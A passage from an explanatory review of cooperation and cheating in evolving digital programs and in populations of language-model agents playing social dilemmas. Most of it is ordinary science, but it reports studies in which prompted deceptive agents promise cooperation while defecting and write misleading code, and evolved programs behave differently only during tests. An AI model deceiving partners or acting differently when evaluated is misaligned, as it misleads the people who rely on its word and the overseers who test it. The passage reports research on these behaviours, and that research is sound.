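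Tierra began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy running. Programs could not write over each other's blocks, but they could read and run each other's code. Random changes occurred during copying. Each program received processor time in turn. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began removing programs, usually the oldest or those that had made the most errors.

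Parasites typically appeared within a few million instructions, and a single altered bit could produce one. The original program marked its end with one pattern and the start of its copying routine with another. In one mutant the two patterns became the same, so the program calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only that much. The offspring had no copying routine, but when it called for one, the search found a neighbour's and the offspring ran that.

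The parasite could outcompete its host because it had only 45 instructions to copy. It harmed the host only by competing for memory and processor time. When hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, and the system removed them because their failed calls counted as errors. The hosts then recovered, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles. Parasites also preserved variety. Ray started a population with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only eight lengths survived. When he added a parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own.

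Some hosts of 79 instructions later resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions then got past their resistance. Another program, which Ray called a hyper-parasite, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

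Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. Among these, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour's code to pass its processor back to the right place. Ray attributed this cooperation to the programs' high relatedness, the assortment condition described in an earlier section. Cooperation also let the programs be shorter. Then a 27-instruction cheater appeared. It sat between two cooperators and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

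Ray's rules influenced what evolved, even though nobody wrote a payoff table. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, shorter programs reproduce faster. Ray studied parasites in detail only in populations under selection for small size. When he gave longer programs proportionally more time, the populations in long runs eventually shifted to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions.

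In Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, the designer has a larger role. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that programs in Avida copy themselves, and those that perform tasks such as adding two numbers get extra processor time, which lets them reproduce faster. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes this as combining self-reproduction with a measure of fitness that the researcher supplies.

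Avida can also include parasites. In the version that *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* describes, they are a separate type from the start, and a free-living program cannot evolve into one. A parasite uses processor time meant for its host, and it can infect only a host that performs at least one of the same tasks. A host can therefore gain resistance by evolving a task that few parasites perform. This is one way parasites could drive their hosts to become more complex, the effect named in the title of *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*.

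### Copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself, but more recent systems start with random bytes. In one called BFF, the simulator repeatedly picks two strings of 64 bytes, joins them, runs the result as a single program and splits it back into two strings. Eventually a string appears that copies itself over its partner, and its copies take over the population.

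Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) asked in *BFF* whether these interactions help to produce the first copier. BFF went through about 5 million programs, on average, before one appeared. Drawing strings at random took about 29 million, but only about 450,000 when half of the bytes were working instructions. Random drawing can therefore produce a copier faster than interactions do, if the mix of bytes is suitable. The copier still needs interactions to spread, because it multiplies only by overwriting other programs.

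### Adding theft

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, built a social dilemma into a system like this. They started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and can store up to 255. The simulator pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into a 64-byte ring. Each program has its own processor, which starts at that program's first byte and can read or write anywhere in the ring. After the processors run, the simulator cuts the ring back into two programs.

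Every instruction uses one unit of energy. The program that executes the next instruction is chosen at random, with a probability proportional to its energy, so a program with 200 units executes on average four instructions for every one its partner with 50 units executes. To reproduce, a program has to write its own code over its partner's. A programmer can write a program that does this in 11 bytes, so 24 units are enough to make a copy and save some energy.

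The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which removes energy from the partner and gives the thief 80 per cent of it. The rest is lost. Suppose each program uses 11 of its 24 units for copying, and a thief takes 16 units once. Leaving out the unit that STEAL itself uses, the program on the left gains:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't steal** | 13 | −3 |
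| **Steals** | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a harsh prisoner's dilemma. A program that doesn't steal gives up 12.8 units and leaves its partner 16, which is only 1.25 times as much, compared with 3 times in the donation game. If energy were the same as fitness, programs that don't steal would need an assortment above 0.8 to do better than those that steal, but random pairing gives an assortment of zero.

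### How much stealing survived

In runs of 6 million rounds, programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes but seldom stole, whatever amount Jha and colleagues set for each theft. The same happened when programs could set the amount themselves.

Frequent mutation might have been breaking the STEAL instruction, so the researchers also ran a test without mutation. They placed working copiers in 1 per cent of a random population and, independently, STEAL instructions in 1 per cent. Thieves increased at first but levelled off at less than 20 per cent of the population. This is a weaker test than the invasions in earlier sections, because the thieves spread through random bytes rather than an established population of programs that didn't steal.

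In another experiment, Jha and colleagues shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder to break. They tried six amounts and four levels of efficiency, with ten runs of each combination. These are the average shares of thieves:

| Amount stolen | Thieves |
|---|---|
| **4** | 11% |
| **8** | 17% |
| **16** | 31% |
| **24** | 8% |
| **32** | 23% |
| **64** | 30% |

The standard errors are between 3 and 5 percentage points. Over the whole experiment, thieves made up about a fifth of the population, so selection limited stealing without eliminating it.

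### Why stealing pays and still limits itself

Within one encounter, energy is useful because it brings more turns. The encounter can be modelled as a race to execute 11 copying instructions, in which Ann's program has the first turn and both programs start with 100 units of energy. If Ann's program starts copying at once, it wins about 59 per cent of the time. If it steals 16 units first, it gets about 57 per cent of the remaining turns instead of half, and it wins about 74 per cent of the time.

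Stealing is less useful when both programs have saved up energy. At the limit of 255, the thief has no room to store what it takes. Stealing 16 then gives it a 56 per cent chance of winning, which is lower than if it had started copying instead. Stealing 64 would still be better than copying, because it leaves the partner with much less energy.

The loss of energy also affects the thief's own descendants, because in Jha and colleagues' model a new copy inherits whatever energy the overwritten partner had left. If a program steals 16 units and then wins, it gains 12.8 units but its copy has 16 fewer, so together they are 3.2 units worse off. Copies of a program that doesn't steal start with more energy and get more turns in later encounters. By saving 13 units a round, a copier can go from 24 units to the limit in 18 rounds, after which it executes more than nine in ten instructions against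 a partner with 24 units.

In one recorded encounter, a program defeated a thief without stealing. The program started with 200 units and the thief with 157. The thief stole 16 units, and the program then overwrote the STEAL instruction that had taken them. A second STEAL later in the thief's code put the thief ahead, 179 units to 165. But when the thief's processor looped back to the beginning, it reached the altered bytes, which sent it to a halt instruction. The other program then began copying itself over the thief.

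Jha and colleagues also propose that thieves starve. If a thief steals an amount d with every copying instruction, each instruction uses 1 unit and destroys another 0.2d. Two programs with 24 units each have 48 between them, so the energy runs out before the thief has finished copying if

11(1 + 0.2d) > 48, which means d > 16.8.

This fits the drop in thieves between 16 and 24 units, and stealing also fell sharply in the test without mutation when the amount rose from 16 to 32. It doesn't fit the recovery at 32 and 64. Starvation should also depend heavily on how much of the stolen energy reaches the thief. At 25 per cent efficiency, the limit is about 4.5 units and five of the six amounts exceed it, while at 95 per cent the limit is about 67 units and none does. Yet thieves made up about a fifth of the population at both efficiencies. The calculation assumes that neither program has savings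 and that the thief can keep stealing throughout, although a partner with 24 units has nothing left after two thefts of 16.

Jha and colleagues' simpler model suggests that the timing of copying matters more. In it, 1,000 agents meet in random pairs, gain or lose energy in a prisoner's dilemma and keep what they have left. Two cooperators gain 2 each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One agent in the pair then overwrites the other, and each agent's chance of doing so is proportional to its energy.

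Defectors took over when the energy after the game decided the winner. If both agents start with 10 units, a defector that exploits a cooperator ends with 13.5 and the cooperator with 8, so the defector wins 63 per cent of the time. Cooperators took over when the energy before the game decided the winner, even though the overwriting still happened afterwards. A defector's gain then comes too late to help it win that encounter. The winner also ends up in both places, which together have gained 1.5 units whichever agent won. Two cooperators gain 4 units between them and two defectors lose 1, so cooperators become richer over time.

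When overwriting came before the game, cooperators again took over, because every agent then played against its own copy. Jha and colleagues next let agents inherit their timing rule along with their strategy. Cooperators took over if mutual defection destroyed energy or left it unchanged. They kept a substantial share of the population if mutual defection added energy.

The Z80 programs don't follow any of these rules exactly. A theft can give the thief more turns within the same encounter, which resembles the version that defectors won. Jha and colleagues leave open why the programs didn't evolve towards that kind of timing.

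### What cooperation means here

Jha and colleagues call programs "cooperative" if they avoid theft that destroys energy, though the researchers acknowledge that these programs still reproduce by destroying their partners' code. They argue that avoiding theft still helps others, since the partner can use the energy that remains. This is true when the partner survives, but if the copying succeeds, the energy goes to the program's own copy, so the program has only avoided damaging what its offspring will inherit. Selection in this experiment favoured programs that didn't waste energy, which is a much weaker trait than a disposition to help strangers.

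Linking energy to reproduction can encourage stealing as well as suppress it, depending on the energy rules. In a further experiment on a grid, Jha and colleagues added an instruction for giving energy away, and stopped supplying free energy to programs that had more than 128 units. Programs stole and gave much more when the richer partner always ran first than when the order was random. When the amount stolen or given was fixed at 16 units and each program supplied the energy for its own instructions, stealing spread through a large part of the population. Giving became dominant when the energy for each instruction came instead from the program whose memory it used.

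### Grids and uneven energy

Programs met at random in the main experiments, but Jha and colleagues also placed them on a grid where each could meet only its four immediate neighbours. Stealing was low in both arrangements when every program received the same energy. On the grid, though, neighbours were often copies of one another, and the programs became more alike and more complex. The researchers measured complexity by how well the population's code compressed, after allowing for how common each byte was.

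The grid made a larger difference when some locations received more energy than others. With random pairing, programs had no steady supply of energy, and they remained simple and low in energy. On the grid, efficient copiers emerged first in the areas with more energy and later spread into those with less. These measurements concern energy and complexity, so they don't show that assortment was needed to suppress stealing.

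### Rewards from outside

Jha and colleagues also gave programs energy for solving arithmetic problems, which brought back a payoff table. Each program could add a fixed number to its own input (the solo task) or add its partner's input to its own (the joint task). The program on the left received:

| | Partner solves joint task | Partner solves solo task |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint task** | 144 | 48 |
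| **Solo task** | 168 | 120 |

This too is a prisoner's dilemma, but when free energy was scarce, the programs came to favour the joint task. Overwriting may again explain why, since the winner's two copies can inherit both rewards. These total 288 if both programs solve the joint task, 240 if both solve the solo task, and 216 if they differ. Programs solved fewer problems when free energy was more plentiful. They also solved the joint task much less often when they had to find their own way to communicate their inputs.

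In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs with an opportunity to reproduce. They split a population of 524,288 random Z80 programs into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that passed a test on three inputs had a 100 per cent chance of an interaction, minus a deduction for long calculations, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. The interaction didn't copy the program, so a program that could calculate but not copy itself was eventually overwritten by one that could copy itself.

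The earliest successful copiers moved their code two bytes at a time with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for calculation. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, and the number of solved problems fell. More compact copiers later replaced them, using a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for solving problems.

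Compact copiers also tolerated mutations better, so they took over even without the tests, but the tests sped this up. Cicala and colleagues then removed the block-copying instructions, and programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. This loop reliably replaced the long chains when the tests rewarded arithmetic, but without the tests the change was still incomplete after 10 million rounds.

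The deduction for long calculations also led many programs to evolve an instruction to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs stopped early only during the test. Their behaviour depended on a part of the processor that held the test input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16, but always held zero during an interaction. A heavier deduction made this test-only stopping more likely. It evolved without any reward for deception, and the programs had no representation of being watched.

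Programs that had to copy themselves had less capacity left for the tasks. When Cicala and colleagues had the simulator make exact copies instead, the programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and solved more of the difficult problems. Programs that copied themselves reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but this variety didn't make them better at solving the problems.

### Language models as the source of mutations

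In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) returned to Core War, using a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and alter the programs. A program may still copy itself during a battle, but its survival to the next stage of evolution depends on an outside score. In each round, the system evolves a new program to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

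Each battle has a fixed number of points, spread evenly over time and shared among the programs still running. If two programs compete for 2 points and one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. As long as either is running, one program's gain is the other's loss, so the two gain nothing by cooperating. The contest selects for survival and the ability to eliminate others.

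The researchers first evolved one program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the evolved programs defeated or tied with 283 of the opponents, but the average program did so against only about 28 per cent. Like the strategies that Axelrod evolved against eight fixed opponents, the programs were suited to the opponents they had trained on.

The programs became more robust over successive rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran the full process from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners on 317 human-written ones. The average share of human-written programs that a winner defeated or tied with rose from round to round, and one program reached about 85 per cent. The best programs tended to run many processes at once, and an opponent had to stop them all. Winners from separate runs became more alike in how they performed against the human-written programs, although their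 code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

Keeping old opponents also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles of the kind that had appeared among Morris's programs in Darwin. The number of cycles fell by 77 per cent when each new program faced ten earlier winners instead of only the latest. In a population that copies itself, a defeated program may disappear, and the pressure to remain able to beat it may disappear too. Digital Red Queen keeps its past winners unchanged, so a new program has to compete against them even if they would otherwise have died out long before.

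## Populations of language-model agents

In Digital Red Queen, a language model wrote the programs, which then fought one another without its involvement. The agents in this section are language models that decide how to treat one another, move by move or by writing a strategy that plays for them. Such an agent has several parts that could spread when it succeeds.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed throughout an experiment. Selection may instead spread a system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before every task), a strategy in plain English that successful agents hand to newcomers as advice, or a program that the model wrote. A few researchers let models compete with one another, as when customers drop one company's model for another's. What spreads affects how to interpret a rise in cooperation. If a new prompt spread, anyone can undo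 the change by restoring the old one, but if one model displaced another, the new behaviour comes from training.

Researchers also differ in how much of the selection process they run. Some let agents play, then copy the successful ones with alterations and let the copies play, so new behaviour can appear. Others measure how a fixed set of agents or strategies fare against one another and calculate which would spread, so their results cover only the behaviours in that set.

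### Advice passed down ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment with successive generations of agents. Twelve agents, all using the same model, played a donor game in which only one player in each pair can give. Each agent started with 10 units. The donor could give any amount, and the recipient received twice as much. Donors and recipients swapped roles every round, and the researchers arranged the pairings so that agents would not meet again.

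A donor could not expect repayment from the same partner, so reputation was its only selfish reason to give. It could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. If nobody gave anything, everyone would finish with 10 units. If everyone always gave everything, the average after 12 rounds would be 30,720 units.

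Before playing, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. The six agents with the most units survived to the next generation. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and wrote their own strategies. This went on for ten generations.

On average over five runs, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer from one generation to the next, while agents using GPT-4o grew slightly poorer in every run. In several runs, agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash grew richer and then sharply poorer. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation with Claude and by 1.23 per cent with Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent with GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 per cent of its units, and one tenth-generation Claude agent opened by giving 62 per cent. Comparable GPT-4o agents opened by giving 20 and 6 per cent respectively.

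Whether Claude agents developed cooperation depended on how much the first generation gave. In the three runs where cooperation developed, the first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where it did not. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a population is bound to end in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to locate one.

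In another version of the experiment, donors could give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's populations became even richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's punished in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

### Selection or rewriting

A trend like Claude's could appear without selection. The new agents revise the advice they receive, and a model might make it a little more generous each time, regardless of which agents survived. Suppose all twelve agents give 50 per cent and six survive by luck. If the six newcomers read the advice and settle on 55 per cent, the next generation averages 52.5 per cent, a relative rise of 5 per cent, which is about as much as in Claude's best run.

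Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility. In the best runs, Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. There was also some sign of selection, though the researchers thought the effect looked weak. In six generations of the Claude run, but only two of the GPT-4o run, the survivors had given more than the agents that were dropped.

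The agents also had access to the rules, including that the best half would survive, so some of the change could have come from their reasoning about how to do well.

### A market with a neutral condition

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, designed an experiment that separates selection from both of these alternatives. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents lost 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they generated.

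Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the simulator picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the Claude that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't adapt by reasoning about the market.

In the neutral condition there was no money. The simulator removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Any steady change there would have to come from the rewriting. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition, in the first and last rounds:

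| | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy market** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Token market** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **Neutral condition** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Selection pressure was strong at the start. An agent that is right 37 per cent of the time loses an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and one that generates 309 tokens loses 209 in the token market. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent must be right 80 per cent of the time in the accuracy market or use no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

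Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the accuracy market, but it also rose to 67 per cent in the neutral condition, where survival was random, so not all of the rise can be attributed to selection. The neutral rise could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, or Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Accuracy in the accuracy market ended significantly above the neutral level, so selection did contribute. The increase in tokens in the accuracy market was not clearly larger than in the neutral condition.

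The token market gives the clearer result, because selection lowered accuracy and token use while rewriting, if anything, raised them. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The surviving prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word", while those in the accuracy market told the agent to work step by step and double-check.

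In the token market, selection for writing fewer tokens also lowered accuracy, although the market put no price on accuracy. Accuracy fell because Claude calculates less reliably when it writes out less of its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82.

The same control would be easy to add to the donor game by choosing the six survivors at random and checking whether Claude's donations still rose. Without it, selection is only one possible explanation for the opposite trends of Claude and GPT-4o. The market provides no evidence about cooperation, because its agents never dealt with one another.

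In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents on various networks played the repeated prisoner's dilemma while their strategy prompts reproduced and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network and in English, French and Hindi, but its stability varied with the network and the language. In the donor game, by contrast, donations by GPT-4o agents dwindled. Agents in that game could respond to a stranger's reputation but not to a partner's last move.

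The dispositions that selection favours also depend on whether individuals or groups compete. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which selection between individuals drove prompts to defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial.

### Aggressive and cooperative strategies from eight models

In 2025, Willis and colleagues introduced a method that needs far fewer calls to a language model. They had a model write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, turned these into code, and ran selection on the code alone. Zúñiga Bolívar applied this method to four Western models in one paper (2026) and to four Chinese models in another, *Not a Monolith* (2026).

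Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated a Moran process with 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a program at random from that attitude's 25 for every match, so it was attitudes that spread through the population. No new programs arose, and each run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude.

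The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs when the model was asked directly for strategies. In the columns marked "errors", 10 per cent of moves were flipped at random. The last row gives the result if payoffs had no effect.

| | Even start | Even start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
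| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| **GLM-5.1** | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| **Neutral drift** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggression did worse than drift for all eight models. Claude's programs show why. Its cooperative programs cooperated with each other 99 per cent of the time but with aggressive ones only 30 per cent, so they retaliated much as tit-for-tat does. Per round, two aggressive programs earned 1.00 each, two cooperative programs earned 2.98 each, and in a mixed pair each earned 1.89. Even when eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, an aggressive agent averages about 1.3 and a cooperative one about 2.2.

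These results largely repeat the old finding about reciprocity in the repeated game, and the models differ mainly in the programs they write when asked for aggressive ones. Qwen's aggressive programs never cooperated, and they took over in only 1 per cent of runs that started from an even split and had no errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs cooperated with each other on 41 per cent of moves, earning 1.99 per round, and took over in 14 per cent of the same kind of runs, the highest rate of the eight models.

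Having a model criticise and revise its own strategies had a similar effect. Claude's aggressive programs then took over in 23 per cent of runs from an even start and in 59 per cent from an aggressive majority. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that a technique for improving strategies may also make aggression more viable. But Claude's revised aggressive programs earned 2.43 of the 3 points available from full cooperation when they played each other, so "aggressive" describes their prompt more accurately than their behaviour.

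Takeovers by Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs also became more common when the prompt disguised the game as a practical situation such as a trade negotiation. They rose from 2 to 24 per cent when the population started evenly split, and from 24 to 65 per cent when it started with an aggressive majority. Under this prompt, cooperative agents earn more than aggressive ones in an even mixture but slightly less when eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, which resembles the pattern of payoffs between tit-for-tat players and defectors.

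Errors helped aggression in every case, most strongly with Qwen. Much of this is probably because retaliators punish each other's mistakes, as two tit-for-tat players do.

The four Western models and the four Chinese models have the same average rate of aggressive takeover from an even start, 5 per cent. Rates vary much more within each group than between the two, so a model's country of origin doesn't predict the outcome here. Each Western model turned its own strategies into code, so its results could reflect its programming skill as well as its attitude. For all four Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar used GPT-5.4 Mini to write the code. When DeepSeek rewrote a tenth of those programs, the rate of aggressive takeover changed by at most 4 percentage points, but whether cooperative or neutral strategies won most often changed in five of twelve cases.

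### Programs that read each other

The strategies in those tournaments could respond only to past moves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave programs access to the opponent's code. They first tested whether language models could understand such code by asking them to read each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time with comments removed and revealing class names replaced, and 84 per cent of the time when every name was gibberish.

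The researchers then gave three objectives to agents running Kimi-K2. Payoff-maximising agents tried to score as much as possible. Cooperative agents tried to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents were told to mislead their opponents where it helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

Two agents played ten matches, and each wrote a new program for every match. Before writing, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and the record of play. During the match, each program also received the opponent's current code. Each pairing of objectives was run ten times in each of two games.

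One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid where coins of both colours appear. A player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Agents with different objectives wrote different programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write feints with any frequency. Payoff-maximisers mixed attack and defence. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its own possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

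All three types scored best against cooperative agents but exploited them only moderately, and deceptive agents did not greatly outscore their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs became simpler from match to match as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, programs generally became more complex.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting shares determined which remained. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires spatial planning. The models had probably also seen many prisoner's dilemma strategies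 in training.

Selection here was calculated after all the matches were over. In that calculation, an objective in a prompt spreads, along with whatever programs Kimi-K2 tends to write and rewrite for it. The result is therefore only loosely a program equilibrium, in which each player would have settled on one program. Each pairing had ten runs, so a small difference in average payoff could reverse if the experiment were repeated.

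### Promises and lies

Agents that can talk can deceive more easily than by writing misleading code. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave agents running Gemma-3-12B one of three personas. Neutral agents were told to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead for their own benefit. The agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one move in ten went wrong at random. In half the games, each agent sent its opponent a short message every round.

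Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89 per cent of the rounds in which they defected. Benevolent and neutral agents almost always kept their promises, and the messages helped them recover from errors. Neutral agents became about twice as likely to return to cooperation after both had defected. With messages, the persona on the left earned on average per round:

| | Neutral | Deceptive | Benevolent |
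|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earned the least against every kind of opponent, so they die out under the replicator equation. The researchers resampled their games 2,000 times to allow for chance in the measured payoffs. With messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the samples. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86 per cent and a deceptive one in 26 per cent.

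Benevolent agents would take over a neutral population, but their initial advantage is only 0.01. Once they had taken over, they would earn 1.90 from each other, whereas neutral agents earned 2.33, so selection would lower the average payoff by nearly a fifth. The benevolent agents were honest, but even with messages they chose to cooperate in only about a third of rounds.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested a game for four players, who either harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters share the apples, while cleaners get nothing that round. At least two players must clean on average, or the waste builds up and the crop shrinks. These are the payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

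| | Deceptive agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Three benevolent, with messages** | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| **Three benevolent, no messages** | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| **Three neutral, with messages** | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| **Three neutral, no messages** | 3.92 | 2.03 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's earnings. It had promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more often than without messages. A deceived player in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with the deceiver, but in this game it can only stop cleaning, which harms everyone in the group.

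The researchers measured payoffs in this game but did not run selection on them. The highest total any mixed group earned was about 11.5, or 2.9 per member if shared equally. A lone deceiver earns more than twice that share, so it would probably spread even if it competed against members of groups without deceivers.

### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes selection among strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The strategies played three games in which individual and group interests conflict: contributing to a public good, sharing a common resource and averting a shared disaster. In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated all three games and everyone's payoff collapsed. In groups of four, more public-spirited strategies survived in the first two games and payoffs were much better, but the disaster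 game showed no such improvement.

Small groups help partly because they differ more from one another. If half the population is public-spirited and groups form at random, the share of public-spirited members typically varies by 25 percentage points between groups of four, but by only about 6 between groups of 64. When groups vary more, public-spirited strategies end up in the more successful groups more often, and this assortment can sustain cooperation in a single round.

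The result appears to conflict with the success of cooperative strategies in the two-player tournaments. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or selection method may explain the difference. The game itself may matter as much, because players in a group of 64 can't direct retaliation at the free rider alone.

Huynh and colleagues studied the disaster game in more detail. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the group does better by reaching the target only when p exceeds one half.

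Five models played in groups of identical copies, at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1:

| | Contribution at zero risk | Games reaching target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5. Every model except Grok contributed about the same at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk, where contributing benefits nobody. Qwen usually contributed 2 a round for nine rounds and then nothing, so its groups missed the target at the last moment. Grok kept contributing after its groups had reached the target.

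Some of this came from the prompt's wording. With a more neutral prompt that also stated that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, but Grok's stayed at 36.7. When asked separately, several models could correctly answer whether contributing would pay at a given level of risk, but this had little effect on how they played.

The researchers measured payoffs in games that mixed two models to find out which model would be favoured by selection. They then calculated how widely each model would spread if users tended to switch to models that earned more.

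The model that selection favoured depended on the number of agents in the population. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At a risk of 0.9, the groups that selection produced reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

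A simplified example shows why. Suppose Gemini agents always contribute 20 units and Qwen agents 18. A group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent contributes 118 in total and fails. If the risk is 0.9, each Gemini agent keeps 2 units on average and the Qwen agent keeps 2.2, so Qwen is ahead in a population of six. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, a Gemini agent shares a group with it only 5 times in 29 and otherwise keeps 20 units. Gemini agents then average about 16.9 units to Qwen's 2.2. Gemini is already ahead in a population of seven, by 5 units to 2.2.

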